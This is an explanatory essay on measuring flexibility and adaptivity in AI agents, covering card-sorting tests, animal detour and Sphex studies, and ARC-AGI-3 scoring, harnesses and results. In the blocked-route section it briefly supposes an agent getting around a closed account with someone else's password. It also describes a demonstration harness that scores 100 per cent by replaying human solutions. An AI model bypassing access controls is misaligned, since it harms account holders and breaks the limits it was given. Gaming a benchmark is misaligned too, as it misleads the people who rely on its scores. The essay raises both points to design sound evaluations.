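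*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a task in which the rewarded option changes once. Across 32 runs with different random seeds, Centaur showed only a weak tendency to abandon the option that was no longer rewarded. The runs varied widely, and in some of them it never switched, even though its training data included a similar task. The study also found that a model that simply repeats the previous choice predicts people's behaviour in this task reasonably well, because people repeat their choices on most trials and rarely need to reverse. To measure a system's flexibility, an evaluator has to let it make its own choices, since accurate predictions of someone else's choices may reveal very little about how flexible the system is.

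### Card sorting

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s. The subject sees a card, for example with two red triangles, and matches it to one of four other cards. A hidden rule determines whether the cards must match by colour, shape or number. The experimenter says only whether each match is right. After a fixed number of correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning, and the subject has to work out the new one.

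*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts the test for language models. A model completes a rule by making five correct matches in a row. A completed rule scores 5 divided by the number of turns it took, an unfinished rule scores 0, and the final score is the average over all the rules. The following invented record has two rules.

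| Turn | Hidden rule | Feature the player matches | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Shape | Wrong |
| 2–6 | Colour | Colour | Right five times |
| 7 | Number | Colour | Wrong |
| 8 | Number | Colour | Wrong |
| 9 | Number | Shape | Wrong |
| 10 | Number | Colour | Wrong |
| 11–15 | Number | Number | Right five times |

The player needed six turns for the colour rule and nine for the number rule, so the scores are 5/6 = 0.83 and 5/9 = 0.56, and the final score is 0.69.

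Haznitrama and colleagues also measure how often a player returns to a rule that feedback has ruled out since the correct rule last changed. They count only turns on which at least one rule has been ruled out, which here are turns 2 to 6 and 8 to 15. On two of these 13 turns, 8 and 10, the player matched by colour after learning that colour was wrong, so the rate of perseverative responses is 2/13, or 0.15. Turn 7 doesn't count because the player couldn't yet have known that the rule had changed.

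The rate can distinguish between players with the same score. A player who found the number rule on turn 8, drifted to shape on turn 10 and then returned to number would also score 0.69, but would never have gone back to colour after turn 7. That player has trouble keeping to a new rule rather than letting go of the old one.

Even a perfect player can't reliably score 1. Suppose there are three rules and every option matches the card on at most one feature. After a change, the player makes one error with the old rule and then has to guess between the other two. Completing the new rule takes six or seven turns, which gives an average score of about 0.77. Luck or cards that match on two features can raise this a little, but a score of around 0.8 is close to the maximum.

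### How language models do at card sorting

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025, using cards described in words and cards shown as pictures. The harder versions added background colour as a fourth rule. Eleven people also took the test, both with and without a record of their earlier moves. The models always had this record, so the fairer comparison is with people who had it too.

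| | Words, 3 rules | Words, 4 rules | Pictures, 3 rules | Pictures, 4 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without a record | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| People with a record | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
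| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

The best models did about as well as people, and GPT-5 made no perseverative responses when the cards were described in words. Because people and the best models both score close to the maximum, the test can no longer rank the strongest systems, but it can still identify systems that have trouble switching.

A low score doesn't always mean that a model can't switch rules. In the three-rule version, Grok 4.1 Fast completed the first rule in six turns when the cards were given in words, but took about 38 turns on average when they were shown as pictures. No rule had changed by then, so it can't have been still applying an old one. It probably had trouble reading the cards. GLM-4.5V did have trouble switching in the four-rule version with words. It completed the first rule in about seven turns but finished only three of the eight rules on average,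 and its rate of perseverative responses was 68 per cent. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by checking how quickly the system learned the first rule.

The sorting rules are the same in both formats, so comparing them also tests tolerance. People scored slightly lower with pictures when they had no record, and about the same when they had one. GPT-5's scores also changed little, while Grok 4.1 Fast's collapsed. However, reading pictures is a separate skill, so the collapse shows only that Grok 4.1 Fast couldn't use its ability to switch in both formats.

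Haznitrama and colleagues found another effect of format in puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a pattern. When models had to write the answer instead of choosing from eight options, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 56 to 38.5 per cent and GPT-5's rose from 54 to 60.5 per cent. Nine people averaged 43 and 44 per cent on the two formats. The change isn't entirely irrelevant to the task, because a list of options lets the solver eliminate wrong answers. A test of tolerance to irrelevant changes should alter only something that doesn't help solve the puzzle, such as the names of the symbols.

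Earlier studies of card sorting disagreed. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model tested was much less accurate than people. People made fewer perseverative errors once they had worked out a new rule, but the models' errors did not become less frequent as the rule stayed in force. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reported that these models were as flexible as people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that a language model did better than people overall and made fewer of the errors that psychologists attribute to inattention. These results may be compatible, because a study's conclusion can depend heavily on which models it includes and how it presents the cards. In Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, scores ranged from below 0.1 to above 0.8 depending on the model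 and the format.

### Detours and blocked routes

In a detour task, an animal can see food behind a transparent barrier and has to move away from the food to get around the barrier. A common version uses a tube open at both ends. The animal first learns to take food from the end of an opaque tube, and the experimenter then replaces it with a clear one. The typical error is to reach straight for the food and bump into the wall. An animal that has never met a transparent surface may make this error because it doesn't see the barrier, so the experimenter should let it get used to one first.

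A maze can show whether an animal has worked out a new route or is following its habits. Suppose three routes lead to food, and the short and medium ones share their final stretch. The animal learns all three and prefers the shortest. The experimenter then blocks the shared stretch. An animal that simply tries its next-favourite route will take the medium one and meet the same block, but an animal that knows the layout will go directly to the long one.

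How flexible an animal appears in a test depends partly on the solution it has to give up. Lea, Chow and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility*, describe experiments in which chimpanzees had to abandon a familiar way of getting food from a puzzle box. They did so readily when the old way was to use one of two handles, but were more reluctant when it involved clearing an obstacle and opening two doors in turn. A single blocked-route test may therefore make a system look more flexible than it is if the old habit is easy to give up.

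An evaluator can give a language-model agent the same kind of test in four steps.

1. Choose a task with two workable means, such as booking either a train or a coach.
2. Run the task several times with only the second means available, to check that the agent can use it.
3. Let the agent succeed by the first means, then disable it partway through a later run.
4. Record how often the agent repeats the failed action, whether it finds the other means, and whether the result still meets the user's request.

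The second step is needed because an agent that doesn't know how to book a coach lacks a capability, so its failure is little evidence of inflexibility. The last step is needed because an agent may find an alternative that the user wouldn't accept, such as using someone else's password to get around a closed account. Some runs should also have no acceptable alternative, to test whether the agent stops and asks for help, which was the right response for the coding agents that couldn't write to a disk.

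### The wasp that repeats itself

The standard example of rigid behaviour is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 account, this once happened forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

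The apparent failure is one of tolerance. Moving the cricket has no effect on the burrow, so it shouldn't make another inspection necessary.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence was much more mixed than the anecdote suggests. The French naturalist Henri Fabre first reported the forty repeats in 1879, but the same account described another colony in which the wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in. Wooldridge also left out a wasp that stopped repeating herself, although the book that was probably his source mentioned her in the same paragraph as Fabre's result.

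| Observers | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Forty repeats by one wasp; in another colony, wasps broke the pattern, some after two or three tries |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One wasp broke the pattern after four repeats on each of two days and seven on another |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | Up to twenty repeats in a related species |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | No more than three or four repeats in another related species |
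| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the pattern, 5 gave up searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The extra visits may also be useful. Teschner noticed that some wasps turn around inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn around outside. Brockmann argued that prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, so a habit of repositioning the prey and going back into the burrow would make sense. An experimenter who assumes that a change is irrelevant may be wrong about what the animal needs.

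More than a third of Brockmann's wasps did repeat themselves to the end of the test, and Keijzer does not conclude that the wasps are highly flexible. But one striking case is weak evidence of how often a behaviour occurs or how the animal behaves elsewhere. Baerends found that wasps of the species that repeated itself up to twenty times could inspect a nest once and adjust how much food they brought to it for the rest of the day. An evaluator who sees an agent enter the same failed command forty times should likewise find out in how many runs this happens before calling the agent rigid.

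### One ability or several

Animal researchers disagree about whether "behavioural flexibility" names a single ability. Lea and colleagues counted 1,867 publications up to the end of 2018 that used the term in their title, abstract or keywords. Some researchers use it for any learning that adapts an animal to its surroundings, and others use it for differences between populations, speed of reversal learning, or success with puzzle boxes. Some behavioural ecologists object that these are different traits and that giving them one name encourages mistaken conclusions about how animals think.

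The disagreement matters most when researchers use one measure in place of another. Louis Lefebvre and colleagues counted published reports of birds finding food in new ways and treated them as a sign of flexibility. Groups of birds with more such reports tended to have larger forebrains than their body size would predict. Lea and colleagues note that this correlation is so reliable that some researchers now use relative brain size as a stand-in for flexibility. This may be reasonable for inventive feeding, but it doesn't follow that birds with large brains are also quick at reversals.

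In serial reversal learning, the experimenter repeatedly swaps the rewarded option, and animals may get faster at switching with practice. Lukas (2024), in *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*, studied this improvement in a species of blackbird. A bird's scores on its first and tenth reversals may measure different things, because the later score also reflects what the bird has learned about reversals.

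*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* points out that researchers often treat flexible behaviour as the best evidence of planning or of understanding other minds, although simpler mechanisms can often explain it. A behavioural definition of flexibility partly avoids this problem because it counts appropriate switching as flexible, whatever mechanism produces it.

More change isn't always better, either. Lea and colleagues discuss a study of 70 shags, a kind of diving seabird, in which females that kept returning to the same feeding sites tended to hatch their eggs earlier and were in better condition. Among 28 oystercatchers that opened mussels by stabbing or hammering, all but one each used only one technique. A bird that keeps using a method that works isn't failing a test of flexibility, because nothing has changed to make another method better.

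As with the components of intelligence, an evaluator learns more from separate scores for tolerance, switching and rerouting than from their average.

### Training data, announcements and chance

A language model may do well on a card-sorting test because it recognises the test. Descriptions of it have been in print for decades, so most models' training text probably includes some. Haznitrama and colleagues' instructions also name the test. A model that recognised it could switch rules after the usual run of correct answers, without using the feedback. To check for this, an evaluator can sometimes leave the rule in place for much longer than usual and see whether the model abandons it anyway, which would show that it isn't responding to a change.

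Inventing new materials is only a partial solution. When Zeng and Wang trained the open models on other sequences from their reversal task, with different words and trial orders, the share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent. The models had evidently learned something about how the task works that carried over to new words. This is a real ability, but a high score after such training doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of change. An evaluator who can't inspect the training data should therefore change the task's structure as well as its vocabulary, for instance by reversing the answers for only two of the four words.

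Instructions can also give away part of the answer. Haznitrama and colleagues told the models that an incorrect match meant either that they had made a mistake or that the rule had changed. They also told the human participants that the rule would change periodically, so the comparison was reasonably fair. But neither group had to discover that the rule could change, which is often the hard part outside a laboratory. Researchers could run the test both with and without the warning to identify systems that can switch rules but don't notice on their own when they need to. Such systems would succeed only with the warning.

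Random variation can look like flexibility. Suppose three systems each make ten choices before a reversal and ten after it. The first gets ten right before and nine after. The second never switches, so it gets ten right before and none after. The third chooses at random and gets about five right each time. An evaluator who looks only at the second set would rank the random system above the one that never switches, although neither responded to the change. An experimenter should therefore check that a system has learned the first rule before changing it.

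Some random variation is nevertheless useful. Lea and colleagues propose a model in which an animal's knowledge determines the strength of each possible response, and flexibility is a parameter in the function that turns those strengths into probabilities. Two animals with the same knowledge can differ in flexibility. For example, one might press a familiar lever 99 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. If the lever stopped giving rewards and neither animal learned from the failures, the first would take about 100 responses on average to try something else, and the second about five. But the second animal would have wasted a fifth of its responses while the lever still worked.

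An evaluator can distinguish this kind of exploration from a response to the change by comparing how much the system's behaviour varies before and after the change. If the system tries alternatives equally often in both periods, it may find the new solution by luck. If, across many runs, it rarely tries alternatives while the old response works but tries them much more often once that response fails, the failure probably caused the shift in behaviour.

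## Measuring adaptivity

An agent that books a coach because the railway line is closed is flexible. If it then checks for engineering work before its next booking, it is also adaptive, because an earlier experience changed what it did later. People use "learning from experience" for several abilities, so an evaluator first has to decide how long a change must last, who may cause it and where the system may store it.

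### How long the change lasts and who makes it

An agent can adapt within a single task, for example by trying another command after an error message. It can also adapt across tasks in one session. For example, after two failed bookings, it may enter the date in the right format on its first attempt at the third. The adaptation can also last, so that the agent still uses the right format in a new session a week later. An agent may correct itself quickly within every task and still repeat the same mistake in each new session.

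The definition in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* requires a system to make the relevant decisions itself, so an agent gets no credit if its user rewrites the instructions after each failure. The book also counts writing a prompt as human tuning, and so classes most large language models as narrow however many tasks they can do. This seems too strict for an AI travel agent, since a user who asks for York instead of Leeds is changing the goal, not teaching the agent how to reach it. An evaluator can allow instructions about what the user wants and exclude advice about how to achieve it.

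The condition that a system can revise its decisions without retraining probably refers to retraining by people, because the book elsewhere treats systems that learn by changing their own weights as adaptive. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. Learning one task must not ruin the others, so an evaluator also has to retest the old tasks after the system has learned a new one.

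The book also proposes an adaptivity index, which compares how many settings people have to choose for a system with how many they would choose for a hand-tuned specialist system, taking into account the two systems' relative performance. The index measures how little human help a system needs rather than how much it learns from experience. An agent that mastered a new game overnight would gain nothing on the index if people still had to choose as many settings for it. The book's stated scope is learning systems that reconfigure themselves, not agents that adapt their behaviour within an episode, so an evaluator who defines intelligence by behaviour needs a different measure.

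### Where the system stores what it learns

A language-model agent can store what it learns in three places. The first is its *context*, the model's current input text, which disappears when the session ends or the text grows too long. The second is a file, where the agent can write notes and read them later. The third is the model's weights, which training can change. These changes last longest but may damage other skills.

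Entrants to the ARC Prize, a yearly competition built on puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, have used all three. In 2024, the best systems relied on test-time training, which means training a model a little more when it receives new puzzles. They solved 53.5 per cent of the private puzzles in the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1. The 2025 winners also used it on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24 per cent on that version, at 20 cents per task.

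*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar games through its context and its notes. It tests guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It then writes the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts to files, which it can still read after the earlier text has dropped out of its context. One version switches to a different set of weights after six hours. This switch is not adaptive, because the new weights were not trained on the test games.

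An evaluator can find out where an agent's learning is stored by removing one store at a time. Suppose a booking website rejects group bookings unless the passengers are in alphabetical order, but doesn't say so. An agent makes ten group bookings, and the evaluator then counts how often the site rejects its eleventh. The results might look like this, averaged over many runs:

| Condition for the eleventh booking | Rejections |
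|---|---|
| Fresh copy of the agent, with no earlier bookings | 5 |
| Same session, notes deleted | 1 |
| New session, notes kept | 1 |
| New session, notes deleted | 5 |

In this invented case, the agent learned the rule and could remember it using either its context or its notes. The last row matches the first, so nothing else carried over. If the site had rejected only two attempts in the last condition, the evaluator would suspect that the weights had changed or that the harness was keeping a record somewhere else. The evaluator needs the fresh copy because an agent that already knew the quirk would get few rejections without having learned anything.

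### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The test above shows whether an agent learned, but not how well it learns compared with other agents. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed that a system is intelligent to the extent that it acquires new skills efficiently. His measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much experience it needed and how difficult the task was.

Suppose two programs both win 80 per cent of their matches at a new card game. The makers of one built in a bidding strategy and let it practise a million hands. The other started with only the information that cards have suits and ranks, and practised 50 hands. They are equally skilled, but the second acquired its skill far more efficiently. One can picture this efficiency as a fraction, with the skill gained and the difficulty of the task on top, and prior knowledge and experience underneath. Difficulty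 matters because a program can do well without understanding much if the test hands closely resemble the ones it practised on.

Testing on unfamiliar tasks also largely avoids the problem of applying Wang's measure of improvement to experts, because even experts have something to learn on such tasks.

Prior knowledge is much harder to measure than experience, which is fairly easy to count. Nobody can list everything a language model absorbed from its training text, let alone express the total in the same units as experience, such as hands of cards played. Chollet's tests deal with this by using puzzles that should require only the basic knowledge nearly all people have, so that knowing more about the world gives little advantage.

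### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most developed attempt to turn this idea into a test for agents. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In earlier versions, a system saw a few solved examples and had to solve another puzzle. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to find out for itself how a game works by playing it.

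The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The original instructions for AI models include "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but they don't explain what winning involves or what the keys do. Nothing on the screen changes until the agent acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so an agent that remembers what it learned has an advantage. The test therefore mainly measures adaptivity within a game. The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only a few kinds of basic knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some things pursue goals.

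They also tried to stop an agent from reusing one game's solution in another. As a practical check, they considered two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. To limit lucky wins, they required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they were more lenient with the introductory levels.

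There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55, the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and intentionally different, so scores on public and private games are not comparable.

### Working out the score

The score is based on how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Thinking, running code and other internal steps don't count as actions. The formula for a completed level is

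S = min(1.15, h / a)²

- **h** is the human baseline, the number of actions that a typical successful player took on that level.
- **a** is the number of actions the agent took.
- **S** is the score for the level. An agent that doesn't complete the level scores 0.

Squaring increases the penalty for inefficiency. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level instead of 50. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the average over all the games.

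The paper illustrates the weights with a game of five levels. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each, and an agent completes the first four:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | h / a | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

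The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 4.75, so the agent scores 4.75 / 15, or 31.7 per cent. The limit for completing four levels is 10 / 15, or 66.7 per cent, so it has no effect here.

The score depends on the order of the results. If the agent had taken 40, 20, 10 and 10 actions, the total would still have been 80, but it would have scored 50.4 per cent. The formula therefore gives a higher score to an agent that starts slowly and gets faster than to one that does the reverse. This suits a measure of adaptivity, although the designers' stated reason for the weights is that early levels are easy and sometimes solvable by chance.

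Published descriptions of the scoring differ, partly because the rules changed in April 2026. The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize explains in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it switched to the median player because one lucky early choice by the second-best player could set a standard that later players had little chance of matching. If the median player needed 10 actions and the second-best needed 8, an agent that took 10 would have scored 64 per cent on that level under the old rule and 100 per cent under the new one.

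The foundation also raised the limit on each level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that an agent could make up for one weak level by doing better than people on others. Descriptions of this limit still conflict. The paper's formula, given above, limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 132 per cent. The paper's text and the foundation's announcement both give 115 per cent as the highest level score. The difference doesn't affect the example above, because the agent never beat the baseline. But an agent that completed levels 1 to 4 in 5 actions each and level 5 in 20 would score 96.5 per cent according to the formula and 85 per cent according to the text.

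### What the human baseline means

Nearly 500 members of the public took part in the human testing, with about ten people trying each game. The foundation describes every game as solvable by people, meaning that at least two people completed it. For the public games, which are easier, it reports 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one of these games completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

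The human baseline uses only the players who finished a level, so for some late levels it may come from two or three people. An agent that scores 100 per cent has done better than a typical member of the public, who would often get stuck. People also played about nine games in a session, so they may have learned something about such games in general. This learning across tasks would improve the baseline, but individual scores wouldn't show it separately.

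The number of actions includes both those used to explore a game and those used to carry out a solution. Suppose one player needs 4 actions to discover the rules and 10 to reach the goal, while another needs 7 to discover the rules but then plans a perfect route of 6. The second player has the better score, with 13 actions against 14, despite learning more slowly. An AI agent could likewise beat people by planning better, even if it learns more slowly. The foundation also estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands each game. Comparing an agent's count with that number would show more clearly how many actions it used on learning or mistakes.

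Penalising extra actions still excludes some unintelligent strategies. StochasticGoose, which won a trial competition in 2025, scored 12.58 per cent by searching widely through actions that were likely to change the screen. Scarfe, who interviewed its creator and the rest of the Tufa Labs team, reports that the approach collapsed once the organisers began to score efficiency.

### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

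When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two newer models scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent, respectively. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent.

In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

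Astra also needed less experience than people. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6 per cent; the 99.9 per cent score came from a lower reasoning setting. The rule change can't explain much of the rise since March, because the foundation estimated in April that the change had added about half a percentage point to scores.

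Several other models have since reached or come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, all in November. The foundation released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores with both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the Standard harness.

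| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure in the table is presumably from the Provider Adapter, as it is well above the model's Standard score. The harness changes the ranking as well as the scores, with GPT-6.2 Astra leading on one harness and Claude Fable 5.2 on the other.

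The test no longer separates the best models from each other when they use the Provider Adapter, but it still separates them from weaker ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 per cent in October and Mercury 3 Preview 0.2 per cent. Tufa Labs won the competition, which required entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware, with a score of 72.6 per cent.

### Whether the model or the harness adapted

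A 37-point difference between two harnesses makes it unclear whether the model or the harness did the learning. The dispute began in July, when OpenAI objected to GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model could see that it had moved a block but not why it had tried the move. According to Noqta, the harness also deleted the oldest text once a conversation passed about 175,000 characters.

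OpenAI reran the public games with two settings already available to its customers. One kept the model's reasoning between actions, and the other summarised old text instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output per game fell to about a sixth. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The result was weaker support for the claim in The Decoder's headline, because the 38.3 per cent was on the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent was on the harder semi-private ones.

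The foundation's tests of GPT-6 Astra show the effect of the harness at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. An agent that has to learn a game over hundreds of moves evidently benefits more from keeping what it has worked out than from thinking hard about the next move. With the Standard harness, Astra had to either work out much of the game again or write very good notes, and more reasoning probably helped with both.

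Even so, the title of Constantin's article is an overstatement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the easier games, also with its reasoning preserved and its old text summarised. Astra scored nearly 100 per cent on the harder games with a similar arrangement, so the model must account for much of the difference. The best score with the Standard harness also rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 81.2 per cent in December, a rise that is hard to attribute to a harness designed to treat all models alike.

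The model's weights and the harness software stayed the same between the first level of a game and the last. The content that the model produced and the harness stored, such as notes, reasoning and summaries, changed. The system therefore adapted only if the evaluator counts this memory as part of it, which the evaluator should decide before comparing scores.

Astra's learning is partly visible in its notes. The model invented a shorthand for the state of each game and used entries such as "extend8 to3" to plan a series of moves. In a separate test, the foundation gave it a harness for writing and running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added one for combat and another to model the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This looks much like learning the rules one at a time. The human players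 had no such tools, so the foundation treats the results of that test as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

A harness can also contain learning that people did in advance. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human solutions, so it learns nothing. Less extreme cases are harder to judge. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and it evidently suited some games far better than others. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one other game but stayed at 0 on another.

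Other designs give the agent a general method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything they had observed, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99 per cent without any change to their weights. The score is weaker evidence of first-attempt performance, because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes similar results from systems that test their guesses against recorded history. Some of these systems also save what they learn in knowledge files, and an evaluator would need to know whether those files were empty when the test began.

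Chollet's rule for the official results is that a harness must not be custom-made for the test or contain knowledge about its format. General settings that every customer can use are acceptable if the tester reports them along with the cost. This rule is sensible because it excludes what people learned about the games but allows a model to remember what it learned itself. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to showing what each model can do with the memory its makers designed for it.

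An evaluator could learn more about how an agent adapts by moving its memory between copies. One copy plays the first four levels of a game and takes notes. Three fresh copies then play the fifth level, one with those notes, one with notes from a different game, and one with no notes. If only the copy with notes from the same game plays well, the notes contain what the agent learned about that game. If all three do equally well, the agent may not have needed to learn anything.

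### What the games leave untested

The foundation does not regard a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each has fixed rules and a definite end. An agent can often establish a rule from a single observation. Outside such games, one observation may be misleading. In the simulated laboratory with noisy measurements, agents tested some candidates too often and others too little. A high score on the games doesn't show that an agent has overcome this problem.

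A player also has no reason to doubt an old rule if the rules stay the same throughout a game. An agent working for a real company has to notice when something it learned last month is no longer true. Tests that switch the rules measure this within a session, but rarely last long enough for the agent's notes to become outdated.

The games also differ from everyday work by allowing unlimited thinking. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Agents may use fewer actions than people but cost much more. Whether actions or money matter more depends on the use. Saving actions is important for a robot that could break something with every wrong move, but not for a program that can practise safely in a simulation.

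ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure lasting change, which is its most important omission as a test of adaptivity. It is designed to measure an agent's first encounter with each game, so its scores don't show whether the agent remembers a game the following week, learns new games faster after playing fifty others, or gets worse at one game after learning another. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas.

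An evaluator could use similar games to test whether experience has a lasting effect on an agent. The agent would play ten games, wait a week, and then play five of the same games and five new ones in a fresh session. A copy with no earlier experience would play the same ten games as the agent's second session for comparison. If the agent needed fewer actions than the copy on the old games, that would show it had remembered them. If it also needed fewer on the new games, that would show it had learned something more general. If it needed more on the new games, that would suggest its earlier experience was hurting its performance.

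## Checking that the three measures measure different things

Testing an agent for goal-directedness, flexibility and adaptivity gives three scores, and reporting them separately is useful only if they carry different information. They may not, because the concepts themselves may be linked. For instance, it may be impossible to explain what flexibility is without mentioning goals. The scores may also be correlated, if systems that do well on one test always do well on the others. These two doubts need separate answers, because concepts can be linked even when measuring one doesn't help us predict the other. Acceleration is defined as the rate at which speed changes, but we can't tell from a car's speed at one moment whether it is accelerating. Measurements of unrelated concepts can also be correlated. In a primary school, the tallest children tend to know the most words, because older children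 are taller and have had longer to learn.

### How the concepts depend on one another

Coelho Mollo describes the four features of intelligent behaviour as an interdefinable cluster and thinks none is more central than the others, but calls goal-directedness the "most primitive and least specific" of the four.

The wording of the characterisation helps to explain this. Each of its four clauses contains "appropriate" or "appropriately", and a change is appropriate only in relation to some goal. An agent that books a coach when the railway line closes has changed its behaviour appropriately if the user wants to reach Leeds, but not if the user wants to ride behind a particular steam engine. Goal-directedness depends less on change, because behaviour can suit a goal without changing. It still depends to some extent on flexibility and adaptiveness, since persistence and plasticity, which Nagel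 treated as signs of a goal, both involve adjusting to circumstances.

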